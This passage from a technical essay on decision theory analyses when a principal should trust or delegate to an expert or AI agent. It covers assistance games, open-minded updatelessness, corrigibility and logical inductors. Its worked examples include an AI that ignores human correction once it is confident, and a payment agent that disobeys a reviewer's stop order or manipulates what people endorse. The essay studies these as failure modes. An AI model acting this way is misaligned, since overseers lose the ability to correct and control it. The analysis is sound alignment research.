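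A single measure of accuracy would not be enough. In an example credited to Richard Pettigrew, the principal gives three states probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The expert knows the truth in states 2 and 3, but in state 1 it gives the three states 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The principal expects the expert to have a lower squared error about every quantity. Yet it would not let the expert decide whether to take a gamble that wins 7 in states 2 and 3 and loses 3 in state 1. The expert always gives states 2 and 3 a combined probability of at least 0.4, so it accepts the gamble in every state. The principal gives them 0.2, and so expects to lose 1. The expert's certainty in the two unlikely states gives it a good average score, but the gamble is worth taking only if the combined probability of states 2 and 3 is above 0.3. In state 1, which the principal considers the most likely, the expert wrongly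 puts that probability above 0.3. The principal would expect to score better than the expert on a strictly proper measure that penalised errors around 0.3 heavily enough.

Some philosophers hold that squared error is the only correct measure of accuracy, and on their view someone can expect another's judgement to be more accurate than their own without valuing it. Dorst and colleagues prefer to allow many measures, partly because this preserves the connection between accuracy and good decisions. That reason won't persuade anyone who has independent grounds for using only squared error. Whichever side is right, a successor's better average score on a set of predictions is not enough to justify handing it every decision.

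The theorem also deals with one quantity at a time. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) points out that characterising trust in all of an expert's estimates together requires a suitable class of measures that summarise inaccuracy over every quantity.

### What the expert has to be like

Total trust can be surprisingly fragile. Suppose the principal gives each of three states a probability of one third, and the expert's probabilities in the three states are

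- (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) in state 1,
- (5/16, 8/16, 3/16) in state 2,
- (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) in state 3.

The principal totally trusts this expert. If the second line is changed to (6/16, 8/16, 2/16), the expert still thinks the true state more likely than either alternative, whichever state that is. But it now mishandles a gamble that pays 5 in state 1, −1 in state 2 and −10 in state 3. In state 2, the expert expects (30 − 8 − 20)/16 = 1/8 and accepts. In the other two states it expects a loss and declines. It therefore accepts the gamble only when the gamble loses, so the principal would do better to refuse the gamble than to let the expert decide.

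Dorst and colleagues explain the failure in terms of the sets of probabilities that the expert might have, called candidates here. Total trust requires each candidate to be a weighted average of the other candidates it treats as possible and its own probabilities after updating on the information that it is the expert's actual set. The principal's probabilities must also be a weighted average of the candidates. In the first version, the expert's probabilities in state 2 meet the requirement, with weights of 1/3 on certainty in state 2, 7/12 on the first candidate and 1/12 on the third. After the change, the only weights that fit include a negative one, which a weighted average does not allow.

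The proof implies that if a principal totally trusts an expert, every candidate the principal considers possible must totally trust the expert too. For tiling, this means that a predecessor cannot totally trust a successor that might itself prefer some fixed option to its own judgement.

### Trusting someone about one subject

Herrmann and colleagues observe that total trust about everything is rare. Most people would let a weather forecaster decide whether they carry an umbrella, but not whether they change jobs. *Local* trust limits the condition to quantities that depend on a particular question, and requires both the "at least" and "at most" versions of it.

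In *Local Trust*, one of the LessWrong posts, Levinstein and co-authors describe a forecaster called Alice, about whom you believe the following.

| Alice's forecast of rain | How often she gives it | Chance of rain when she does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

You give rain a probability of 40 per cent before hearing a forecaster's estimate. If you learn only that her estimate is 75 per cent or more, you move to 75 per cent, as trust requires. But if you learn that it is exactly 75 per cent, you move only to 70, so you trust her about rain without adopting her probabilities.

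A bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't is worth taking if the chance of rain is above 72 per cent. You put the chance at 40 per cent, so you would decline. Alice would accept when her forecast is 75 or 100 per cent. The first case costs you $2 on average and the second wins you $28, so letting her decide is worth −$2/3 + $28/15 = $1.20. You would do better still to hear her forecast and then decide for yourself. You would accept only when she was certain of rain, which is worth about $1.87. Trusting Alice means preferring her judgement to your current judgement, and you may still be able to improve on hers once you hear it.

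A reader asked whether it was intended that you know more about Alice's calibration than she does. The reply was yes, because Alice is an expert on rain and need not be an expert on her own reliability. In a simpler case, you initially give rain a 50 per cent chance, and Alice will forecast either 60 or 40 per cent. If hearing 60 would make you certain of rain and hearing 40 would make you certain of no rain, you should let her bet for you, even though you think her forecasts are far too cautious.

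Your trust in Alice is local because you trust her about whether it rains, but not about every bet that also depends on her forecast. Suppose the $28 bet is cancelled unless her forecast is 75 per cent. She would still accept it at that forecast, and you would lose $2 on average each time. Global trust is much stronger because it also covers bets like this. When an expert is certain of its own probabilities, valuing it in every decision requires full Reflection, but valuing it on a single question does not.

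The theory of local trust is less complete than the theory of global trust. Dorst and colleagues show that valuing someone on a question implies totally trusting them on it, but they only conjecture the converse.

### How valuing differs from Faith in Argmax

Valuing has the same form as Faith in Argmax, the assumption that Demski and colleagues used in the earlier version of their third theorem. The two conditions are

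E_π(S) ≥ max over O of E_π(O),

V(a, J(a)) ≥ max over b of V(a, b).

The left side of each is a choice that the agent can describe but may be unable to predict, and the right side is the best choice it can name now. The left-hand choices differ in whose beliefs make them. S is the option that looks best to the other agent, while J(a) is the action that looks best to the agent itself once it has finished its calculation.

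Valuing is much easier to reconcile with the Vingean principle than Faith in Argmax is, because Faith in Argmax leaves a coherent agent almost no room for uncertainty about its own choice. In the two-state example, the principal has no idea which bet the expert will choose, yet it expects 1 from the expert's choice and 0 from either particular bet.

The two conditions also evaluate named options differently. V(b) is calculated by supposing "I do b", which reveals what the agent's calculation returned, whereas E_π(O) averages the payoff of O over all states, including those where the expert would have rejected it. The earlier choice between a bank transfer and a cheque therefore causes no conflict under E_π, and leaving it to a better-informed successor has a higher expected payoff than choosing either method in advance.

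The framework is this simple because its definition of an option assumes fairness, meaning that the payoff may depend on the state and the option but not on who chose the option or how. The earlier case of the two firms' fraud lists breaks this assumption, because the value of withholding depended on whether the payment agent bound itself or decided freely. The framework also treats a predictor's past prediction as part of the state, so an agent that ranks options this way takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

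Valuing a successor is also weaker than having no wish to modify it. The original two-state expert, for example, declines the gamble that wins 1 in state a and loses 9 in state b. It declines in both states, because even in state a it is only 80 per cent sure of being there. If its predecessor could edit it to treat 80 per cent as certainty, the expert would accept the gamble in state a and still decline it in state b, for an average gain of ½. The predecessor would therefore make the edit, even though it values the expert in every decision. Valuing a successor does exclude any wish to force it into an option chosen in advance, which is the only kind of modification that the third theorem considered.

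## Trusting an agent whose values differ or must be learned

Total trust concerns an expert's beliefs, so it settles whether to delegate only when the expert and the principal have the same goals. People often delegate without being sure of this. A client may hire a financial adviser despite disliking the fees, because the adviser knows more about investments. A company may gain from letting an AI system handle its invoices even if the system's goals differ somewhat from the company's. Herrmann and colleagues extend the earlier framework to such cases by adding the agent's own utility function and its reach, meaning the options and problems it can access.

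### What delegating every decision requires

In the extended framework, an act leads to some consequence in each state of the world. The principal's utility function u assigns each consequence a number, and the agent's function V may assign it a different one. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility under its own beliefs and V. The principal may be uncertain about both the agent's beliefs and V.

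Let B(M) be the act that the agent picks from a menu M. The principal values the agent if, for every menu M and every act a on it,

E_π[u(B(M))] ≥ E_π[u(a)].

If V is the same as u, this is the definition of valuing from before. If the two can differ, Theorem 3.4 states what valuing requires. Call a full description of the agent's beliefs and utilities its profile. The principal values the agent if and only if, for every profile k that the agent might have and all acts a and b,

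if E_π[u(a) | k] > E_π[u(b) | k], then E_k[V_k(a)] > E_k[V_k(b)],

where E_k is the agent's own expectation. So if learning the agent's beliefs and values would lead the principal to prefer a to b, the agent must prefer a to b as well. The theorem has four conditions:

- *Clarity*: the agent is certain of its own beliefs and utilities.
- *Richness*: given any two acts and any event, there is a further act that matches one of them if the event happens and the other if it doesn't.
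- *Constant acts*: there are two consequences, one of which the principal strictly prefers, and for each there is an act that brings it about in every state.
- *Stochastic choice*: if the agent is indifferent between two acts and picks one, there is another possible state in which it has the same profile and picks the other.

The proof turns any disagreement into a menu on which delegation does badly.

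1. Suppose that on learning profile k the principal would prefer a to b, but an agent with that profile prefers b.
2. By richness, there is an act a* that matches a if the profile is k and matches some fixed act c otherwise. There is also an act b* that matches b if the profile is k and c otherwise.
3. Offer the agent a choice between a* and b*. If its profile is not k, the two have the same result. If its profile is k, it is certain of this by clarity, and it picks b*.
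4. The principal therefore expects less from delegating than from a*, so valuing fails.

The argument also covers an agent that is merely indifferent between a and b if the agent chooses stochastically, because there is then a state in which it picks b. Conversely, an agent that meets the theorem's requirement always picks an act that the principal would rank highest if she knew the agent's profile, so no fixed act can do better. This last step requires that how the agent breaks ties be unrelated to the true state.

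The theorem also constrains beliefs. If the agent thinks event X more likely than event Y, the principal must think X at least as likely as Y once she learns the profile. Otherwise, for a prize they both want, she would rather bet on Y and the agent on X. Mistaken beliefs therefore cannot make up for mistaken values.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment, and that opaque AI systems can only make this harder. But the requirement is strict partly because valuing does not depend on the size of a loss. An agent that overrates prompt payment by one cent fails if that cent decides the choice on some menu, just as an agent that would ruin the company fails. The clarity condition also restricts the theorem. It excludes the two-state expert that the principal was right to value, because that expert is unsure of its own beliefs. The theorem therefore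 leaves open what valuing such an expert would require if its values differed too.

### A bet on rain

If the menus are less varied, the principal can delegate despite disagreeing with the agent. Suppose the agent is the overcautious forecaster from before, who reports a 0.6 or 0.4 probability of rain, although the principal would treat either report as conclusive. The principal gives rain a probability of 0.5 and will face a single bet that wins 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it doesn't, where x is between 0 and 1.

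An agent that assigns probability p to rain expects to gain p(1 − x) − (1 − p)x = p − x from the bet, so it accepts when p is greater than x.

| Value of x | What the agent does | Worth of delegating | Worth of the principal's own best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | accepts on either report | 0.5 − x | 0.5 − x |
| between 0.4 and 0.6 | accepts only on 0.6 | ½(1 − x) | 0.5 − x or 0, whichever is greater |
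| above 0.6 | declines on either report | 0 | 0 |

In the middle range, the agent bets exactly when it will rain, which is better than anything the principal can do by herself. At x = 0.5, for example, delegating is worth 0.25 and choosing alone is worth 0. Outside that range, the agent does what she would have done. Delegating is therefore at least as good for her as choosing alone, whatever x turns out to be.

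Now let x be 0.9 and suppose she learns that the agent's report is 0.6. She is certain of rain, so she would accept the bet and win 0.1. The agent declines because it expects 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. They also disagree if x is 0.1 and the report is 0.4, because the agent accepts and she would decline.

This does not contradict the theorem, because a single bet on rain is not a rich set of acts. A rich set would also include a bet at x = 0.9 that is void whenever the agent reports 0.4. Taking that bet in every case is worth ½ × 0.1 = 0.05 to the principal, but the agent would always turn it down, so she would no longer value the agent.

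The principal and agent have the same utilities here, so Herrmann and colleagues present the bet as a case of epistemic disagreement in the version published in 2026. Differences in values can be harmless for the same reason. Suppose that half the invoices from unfamiliar suppliers are fraudulent and that holding a genuine one costs the company a $500 late fee. The company can't tell which are genuine, so it holds them all and loses an average of $250 per invoice. A payment agent can tell, but it values every prompt payment at $5,000 more than the company does.

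If the invoices are for $20,000, the agent pays the genuine ones and holds the fraudulent ones, because its $5,000 bonus does not make up for losing $20,000. Delegating saves the company $250 an invoice. If the invoices are for $4,000, the agent pays the fraudulent ones too, which costs the company $2,000 an invoice on average. The company should therefore delegate the large invoices and handle the small ones itself. If it has to delegate both or neither, it should delegate when at least seven in eight are large, because the average loss per invoice is then at most $2,000 × ⅛ = $250, the amount that delegating saves.

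### Reach

That last calculation is a simple case of the scoring method that Herrmann and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Jason Konek. The method uses a probability distribution μ over the gambles that someone might be offered. Accepting a gamble that loses and declining one that would have won are both errors. A decision-maker's loss L is the average amount lost or forgone through these errors. If principal and agent would face the same gambles, the principal should delegate when the agent's L is no greater than her own.

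An AI system may not face the same gambles, however. It might have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation techniques, or get into situations that people would not, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. A principal who trusts an agent's judgement on every problem might still be wise not to deploy it if doing so would bring worse problems. To compare different distributions, the method also includes the gain G, the average winnings from gambles rightly accepted. The score is S = L − G, and lower is better.

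In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and the same values, but Bob can reach two boxes that Alice cannot. Each box contains one of the payoffs listed, all equally likely. Both open a box if its average payoff is not negative.

| Box | Possible payoffs | Choice | Loss | Gain | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | −6, 3, 9 | open | 2 | 4 | both |
| A₂ | −8, −4, 12 | open | 4 | 4 | both |
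| A₃ | −10, 2, 3 | leave shut | 1.67 | 0 | both |
| A₄ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | open | 0 | 2.5 | Bob |
| A₅ | 5, 5, 5 | open | 0 | 5 | Bob |

Alice's loss averages 2.56 over her three boxes and her gain averages 2.67, so her score, which is loss minus gain, is −0.11. Bob's loss averages 1.53 over his five boxes and his gain averages 3.10, so his score is −1.57. Alice should delegate to Bob because his score is lower, even though he is no wiser than she is.

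Alice makes an average of 0.67 a box and Bob makes 1.90, so she should delegate to him even if he keeps a fee, as long as it is below 1.23 a box. Herrmann and colleagues add that an agent trying to minimise her payoff would still be worth using if its worst option were better than her best. Conversely, a slightly misaligned agent with access to terrible options could do great harm.

The score is flawed when the two distributions differ, because it penalises missed winnings even when declining was the right choice. For example, leaving shut a box that contains −100 or 90 with equal probability is sensible and pays 0, but it adds 45 to the loss. Suppose an agent meets this box half the time and otherwise opens one that always pays 4, while Alice alone would always open a box that pays 1. Delegating would double her average income from 1 to 2, but the agent's score is 20.5 and hers is −1, so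 under the rule she would not delegate. Comparing expected payoffs directly avoids the problem. When both face the same gambles, comparing losses is equivalent to comparing expected payoffs, so the simpler rule is sound.

All of this requires the principal to have probabilities for the agent's beliefs, values and reach. She could learn them from experience when decisions are small and repeated. In preliminary simulations by Herrmann and colleagues, a standard learning algorithm settles on the right choice about whether to delegate. Trial and error is less useful when a single mistake could do serious harm. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) do not assume a probability of misalignment. They study what a designer can achieve in the best and worst cases when an AI's objective may be either the designer's own or opposed to it, and the designer can limit what the AI decides. If the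 designer knows no bounds on how likely the AI's risky choices are to succeed, every improvement in the best case makes the worst case worse by the same amount. Someone who maximised expected payoff and faced only those two cases would then delegate more exactly when the good case seemed more likely than the bad one.

### Agents that infer what people want

Designers could have an agent learn the principal's values, rather than give it fixed values and measure how far they are from the principal's. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two co-authors, gave the standard model of this, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and an AI act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the AI's action a_R and a parameter θ that represents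 what the human wants. Only the human observes θ, but both know the prior probability of each θ.

Because the human and the AI share the same reward, the human has a reason to teach and the AI has a reason to learn, without either being added as a separate goal. Suppose that paying an invoice at once is worth 10 if the company cares most about speed and −20 if it cares most about caution, and that holding it is worth 0. The AI gives speed a probability of 0.6, so paying at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the AI instead waits for a human to show what the company wants, and pays only if the answer is speed, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is higher than that of paying at once or simply holding the invoice.

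But this deference depends on the human knowing the answer. Suppose the AI's probability for speed has risen to 0.9. Paying at once is now worth 7. Following the human is worth 9 if the human is always right, but only 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8 if the human is right 80 per cent of the time. By its own estimate, the AI would then do better to ignore the human. So an AI that expects people to make mistakes about what they want has less reason to let them correct it as it grows more confident.

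Recent work has made assistance games far more practical. Earlier experiments used about ten possible values of θ or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a human and an assistant to learn to cooperate over repeated rounds. This line of work still assumes that the human knows the objective from the start, as in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026).

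Demski wants to drop this assumption, because people are uncertain about their own values and may not even have a list of the possibilities. He proposes combining value learning with a modified form of updateless decision theory, in which the agent defers to a prior that it does not yet have.

### Open-minded updatelessness

The idea began with Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*. They worry that early AI systems might rush to commit before their rivals do, and later think of a possibility that would have changed the commitment. A limited agent's prior may leave out relevant possibilities, and ordinary conditioning can't add them because it only shifts probability among hypotheses the agent already has. An open-minded agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of something new, then uses the revised prior to re-evaluate its plan.

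In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), Demski argues that updateless agents need to revise their priors more widely than this. He begins with a repeated form of counterfactual mugging, using Nesov's original stakes of $100 and $10,000. You lose the coin toss and pay. Omega then returns every week, forever, with the same offer based on the same toss.

A UDT agent still values each weekly payment by its prior, at ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so it pays every time. After ten years it has given up $52,000 for a possibility it has known to be false since the first week. Demski expects this to make many people uneasy, and more so if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin.

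The example did not persuade everyone. One reader pointed out that it resembles a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and others were content to keep paying. Demski conceded that the example conveys the intuition only to people who already have it.

He thinks another example is stronger. Suppose your prior gives some probability to a world run by lizards, who reward anyone whose policy is to update on what they see. With the smaller stakes used earlier, a policy of paying Omega was worth $45. If your prior gives Lizard World a probability of one in a thousand, a reward there of more than $44,955 makes UDT refuse to pay on Earth. Evidence that you live on Earth makes no difference, however strong it is, because only the prior probability counts. A prior broad enough to let an agent learn about almost any world will contain many such hypotheses.

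A reader objected that ordinary agents have the same trouble, since such an agent might avoid apples all its life in the hope of a reward in heaven. Demski replied that an updating agent can at least lower the probability of heaven as evidence comes in, whereas an updateless one keeps the original weight. Another reader suggested that worlds rewarding opposite policies might cancel out. Demski doubted they would cancel exactly, but admitted he had overstated how completely the problem would prevent learning.

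### Learning which prior to use

One remedy in the essay is a condition called *Eventual Learning*. Pₙ is the agent's prior after updating on its first n observations. At time t, the agent follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) may lag far behind t but grows without limit, so the agent eventually updates on every observation.

Suppose that in week t the agent uses only what it had learned by week t/10. If Omega tosses a coin only in the first week, the agent pays for nine weeks, then takes the result into account in week 10 and stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent keeps paying, because the latest result is always too recent for it to use.

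But such an agent does not tile. In week 9 it still uses the original prior, which values each future payment at $4,950, and it can foresee that it will stop paying next week. If it can bind itself to continue, and Omega treats this like any other way of being disposed to pay, it will bind itself. Demski has an imaginary critic raise this objection, and answers that nobody had shown that UDT would choose not to modify itself either. That answer is weaker now than in 2024, because Theorem 1 of *Understanding Trust* shows that UDT 1.1 chooses not to modify itself under Policy Fairness. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that UDT can refuse to learn, but does not endorse it as a rule of rationality.

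A more basic answer is that an agent need not treat its own prior as the right one. Demski points out that the critic's claim, that every agent must regard its own beliefs as the best available, holds only in comparison with beliefs the agent can write out in full. An agent can therefore defer to a prior that it cannot yet describe but would endorse after more thought. This applies total trust to the choice of prior. An agent that trusted its later prior in this way would not want to bind itself in week 9. The repeated mugging is not obviously such a case, because the agent learns how the coin fell but nothing to suggest that it was wrong to give the coin even odds in its original prior.

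Demski gives a case where deferring seems clearly right. Suppose people have perfected UDT and know exactly what they value, but can't tell which of two priors, P₁ and P₂, represents their beliefs, though the AI will be able to work it out. P₁ is in fact correct, and P₂ is so bad that even an AI using UDT with equal weight on both would cause an outcome that is catastrophic according to P₁. People would want the AI to find out which prior is correct and drop the other.

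A reader asked why ordinary UDT could not manage this. A UDT agent seems to learn perfectly well when it is offered two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which. If the agent has time, it runs the computation and opens the right envelope. Otherwise, it opens neither.

Demski agreed that UDT learns when its hypotheses behave like this, but gave a case where they do not. An AI does not know whether rainbows or puppies are what matters. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter, but filling it with puppies is worth only 90 if puppies matter, because puppies are harder to make. The AI gives each hypothesis a probability of ½ and will later find out which is true. The middle column below gives the expected value of each policy.

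| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own world | Each hypothesis values both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| always rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| always puppies | 45 | 90 |
| make whichever turns out to matter | 95 | 95 |
| make whichever turns out not to matter | 0 | 95 |

In the right-hand column, the hypotheses are what Demski calls *nosy neighbours*. If rainbows matter, they also matter in the possible world where puppies are supposed to matter instead, and the same goes for puppies. The best policy is now to make rainbows whatever the evidence shows, so the AI does not learn what to value.

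The hypotheses have to be quite nosy for this to happen. If each gives the other world a weight of n, where 1 is full weight, always making rainbows is worth 50(1 + n), which exceeds 95 only when n is above 0.9. In general, n must exceed the ratio of the smaller value to the larger. If rainbows were worth 1,000 and puppies still 90, a weight of just over 0.09 would be enough. A value learner is therefore most at risk from hypotheses that assign very large values. Demski claims only that a broad prior will include nosy hypotheses and that they are hard to rule out in advance, not that they are sensible.

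Another suggestion, from Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor, is to have the possibilities bargain with one another. Suppose you have $500 in either branch, and Omega will ask you for $100 five times, paying $10,000 in the other branch each time you agree. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of what the parties end up with.

| Times you agree | Wealth if the coin favours you | Wealth if it does not | Product |
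|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Under the bargain, the agent pays twice, whereas maximising expected money would mean paying all five times. This fits the intuition that one should make some sacrifice for other possibilities, but not an unlimited one. Demski calls the analysis hand-wavy. The agent in the branch where Omega is paid gains nothing from the bargain, so it is unclear why it would take part unless the deal belonged to some larger exchange.

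Soto doubts that any theorem can settle what an agent should update on. He objected that some environments might leave an agent worse off for revising its prior, just as others leave it worse off for learning how a coin fell. Demski was willing to assume that such environments don't occur, as long as the resulting theory still gave reasonable results when they did. This would be a kind of fairness assumption, like those behind the existing tiling theorems.

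### The suggestion about corrigibility

Demski suspects that open-minded uncertainty about values would solve the problem of corrigibility. An AI that takes its current prior and values as final has a motive to stop people from changing them, whereas one that treats them as provisional, and aims at whatever standard people would settle on, should welcome a correction as progress towards that standard. It should do so even when the correction introduces an idea it had never considered. An agent in an ordinary assistance game can't do this, because its list of possible θ is fixed.

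No theorem supports this yet, and open-mindedness seems to remove only one of the obstacles. The AI that ignored the human at 80 per cent accuracy did so because it was confident that it already knew what the human wanted, not because it was attached to the wrong values. An open-minded AI could become just as confident by predicting what people will conclude on reflection. Suppose a reviewer orders the payment agent to stop, and the agent is 95 per cent sure that the company would, on reflection, want it to continue. If the agent aims to follow the company's considered view, it has a reason to disobey. It would stop only if it also thought that the reviewer's order was better evidence of that view than its own prediction, and nothing in the proposal ensures that it will think so.

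An AI that aims at whatever people come to endorse may also find it easier to change what they endorse than to satisfy it. A theorem would need a standard that the AI cannot make easier to meet by manipulating people, such as what they would have concluded without interference. It would then also need a definition of interference.

An agent that plans for every prior it might come to accept must represent each of them within its present beliefs, which is difficult because the priors may be larger than those beliefs. Logical inductors have the same problem with their own future belief states. Any proof would also have to show that the agent won't modify itself to remove its openness to new priors, and nobody has proved such a tiling theorem.

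### Feedback from people who are unsure

Assistance games treat a person's actions as evidence about values that the person knows. In Demski's agenda *Learning Normativity*, the people giving feedback are themselves unsure what is right and do not fully endorse their own reactions. Demski concludes that people cannot give any kind of feedback that an AI should trust completely, and that they cannot write down a perfect loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) at any level.

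Suppose a reviewer labels 100 of the payment agent's decisions as good or bad and expects about five of the labels to be wrong, without knowing which. An agent trained to match every label will learn the mistakes too. The agent could be given a model of how reviewers err, but people wrote that model too, so it may also be wrong, as may any rule for correcting it. Each remedy assumes a perfect standard one level up, but according to the agenda, there is no such standard at any level.

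A follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, connects this with the way strong optimisation tends to magnify small errors in a goal. The usual response is to make the AI uncertain about values, but it still needs some rule for reducing that uncertainty. Demski therefore sets out requirements, but not a design, for a learning system. It should be able to accept feedback that the people giving it are unsure of, reinterpret old feedback in light of what it has since learned, and take feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer itself.

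In *What comes with cheap math?*, Demski gives the same problem as one motive for his current work, which models both human and AI progress as logical inductors. If people's moral views are still developing, it makes sense to ask when people should trust an AI whose views are developing alongside theirs.

### Agents that serve several people

The work discussed so far assumes one principal. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties, such as companies or states, that build a machine to act for both. The parties have different utilities and different beliefs. The usual proposal, based on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, is to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Critch shows that this can leave both parties worse off than they need be.

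The aim is a Pareto optimal policy, one that nobody can improve for one party without making it worse for the other. Assuming that the machine can choose between policies at random, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises

w₁E₁(U₁) + w₂E₂(U₂)

for some weights w₁ and w₂ that are not negative. Here E₁ is an expectation under the first party's beliefs and E₂ under the second's, so the machine must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own view of the world. As observations arrive, it must also multiply each party's weight by the probability which that party gave to them.

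Suppose firms A and B start with equal weights, and only one can get a later prize. Before then, the machine will learn whether a supplier has passed an audit. A puts the chance of a pass at 0.9 and B puts it at 0.3. If the supplier passes, the ratio of A's weight to B's is 0.9 to 0.3, so A has three quarters of the total and gets the prize. If the supplier fails, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.7, so B has seven eighths of the total and gets the prize.

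Firm A expects to win with probability 0.9 and firm B with probability 0.7, so both prefer this arrangement to a coin toss. A machine with fixed, equal weights would be indifferent between the two. The changing weights settle a bet that each firm expects to win. If the firms had the same beliefs, the weights would not change and Harsanyi's rule would apply again.

Under this result, the machine can trust itself even when its owners do not trust it. Critch proves that a Pareto optimal policy is also the best policy for a single agent that starts out unsure which party's outlook is true, so the machine has no evident motive to revise its weights, though its owners may. After a failed audit, firm A has an eighth of the weight and would gladly rewrite the machine, although it agreed to the arrangement beforehand. Firm A is then in the same position as someone whom Omega asks for money after the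 coin toss.

Critch assumes that each party knows what the other believes and wants. A machine that had to learn this from the parties would give them a reason to mislead it. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, note that impossibility theorems about voting apply to an AI that learns the preferences of several people and serves them all. They study a game in which the AI first watches people choose among options for themselves, then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Anyone who wants to exaggerate a preference must choose a worse option for themselves, which reduces the incentive to mislead.

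## When one logical inductor should trust another

People may come to rely on AI systems while both are still learning. In work from 2026, Demski models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, and asks when the first should defer to the second. Demski hopes the answer will also help explain when recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, goes well and when it goes badly.

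These agents update on what they learn, unlike the updateless agents of the tiling theorems. Demski previously looked for decision procedures that are trustworthy in the broadest possible set of decision problems, but he now gives priority to modelling something closer to the work of the leading AI labs. The change shows in his mentor profile for researchers who apply to work with him. One version begins with an agent trusting itself and rates familiarity with UDT above familiarity with logical induction. Another version describes a project that relies heavily on logical induction and does not list UDT among the skills it asks for. This change in priorities does not solve the problems that made UDT attractive.

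### An inductor's trust in its own later beliefs

The earlier results concern a single inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a logical inductor as a market where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. The share's price is the probability the inductor assigns to the sentence.

Eisenstat's tiling result used the fact that an inductor's estimate of a quantity agrees, in the limit, with what it expects to estimate later. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved a conditional version in 2016, which they call self-trust. Roughly,

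P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that vanishes as the days go by". Suppose the inductor thinks a sentence unlikely today. If we ask how likely the sentence would be, supposing that next month's probability for it is above 0.95, the inductor will still answer at least 0.95.

The exact statement takes more care. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1, Eₙ the inductor's expectation on day n, and f(n) some later day. Let w be a weight that depends on the later estimate of X. It is 0 if that estimate is t or less, 1 if the estimate is above t + δ, and rises steadily in between. Then

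Eₙ(X · w) ≈ Eₙ(E_f(n)(X) · w).

The weight is zero unless the later estimate is above t, so the right-hand side is at least t · Eₙ(w). This gives

Eₙ(X · w) ≳ t · Eₙ(w).

If w could only be 0 or 1, the inequality would mean that the inductor totally trusts its later self, in the sense that it expects X to be at least t when it learns that its later estimate will be above t. The result holds for any sequence of quantities, one for each day, that a fast program can write down.

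The weight has to rise gradually because some sentences are about the inductor's own later probabilities. Let φ be "on day f(n), the inductor will give φ a probability below ½". If the inductor learns that the later probability is at least ½, it should give φ a probability of 0, because φ is then false. A trust condition with a sharp threshold would therefore fail. The inductor's probability for such sentences converges on ½, so closely that no fast program can tell which side it will fall on. The gradual rule gives almost no weight to a later probability barely above ½, so the condition still holds.

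### Why the result does not cover a second inductor

Self-trust can be understood through a trade. Suppose the market's price today for X · w were persistently lower than its price for E_f(n)(X) · w. A betting strategy could buy the first, sell the second and keep the difference. On day f(n), when the weight w and the new price of X are both known, the strategy would sell w shares of X at that price and receive exactly what it owes. It could repeat this risk-free profit again and again, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out.

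The last step works only because the later price comes from the same market. If w and the later estimate come from a different inductor, the strategy owes an amount set by that inductor's estimate but can sell its shares only at its own market's price, and the two need not be close.

Some disagreements between inductors can last forever. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, an inductor's probability for it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, and the definition of a logical inductor doesn't fix that value. The human inductor might settle near 0.9 and the AI near 0.2, with no fast betting strategy able to exploit either of them. The human inductor could have access to the AI's probability and still keep its own.

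Different evidence can make inductors disagree more. Conditioning an inductor on a sentence consistent with its axioms yields an inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. We could therefore condition one copy of an inductor on an undecidable sentence and another copy on its negation, so that each is certain of the sentence it was given. Neither should trust the other about the undecidable sentence. If some moral questions are like undecidable sentences, further thought alone would not bring people and an AI to agree about them.

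The human inductor can learn from the AI's record on questions that get settled. Suppose it sees the AI's forecasts as they come in, and 95 per cent of the sentences that the AI gives a probability of at least 0.9 consistently turn out to be true within a month. A strategy that bought those sentences whenever the human market priced them below 0.95 would make a steady profit, so the price has to rise to about 0.95. If only 60 per cent turned out to be true, the price would fall to about 0.6.

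But such a record supports trust only on the kind of question that produced it, and it doesn't protect against a sudden change. An adviser might be accurate for ten thousand days and badly wrong on the next. The betting strategies that relied on it would lose only a limited sum, which the definition permits even if the most important decision was made that day.

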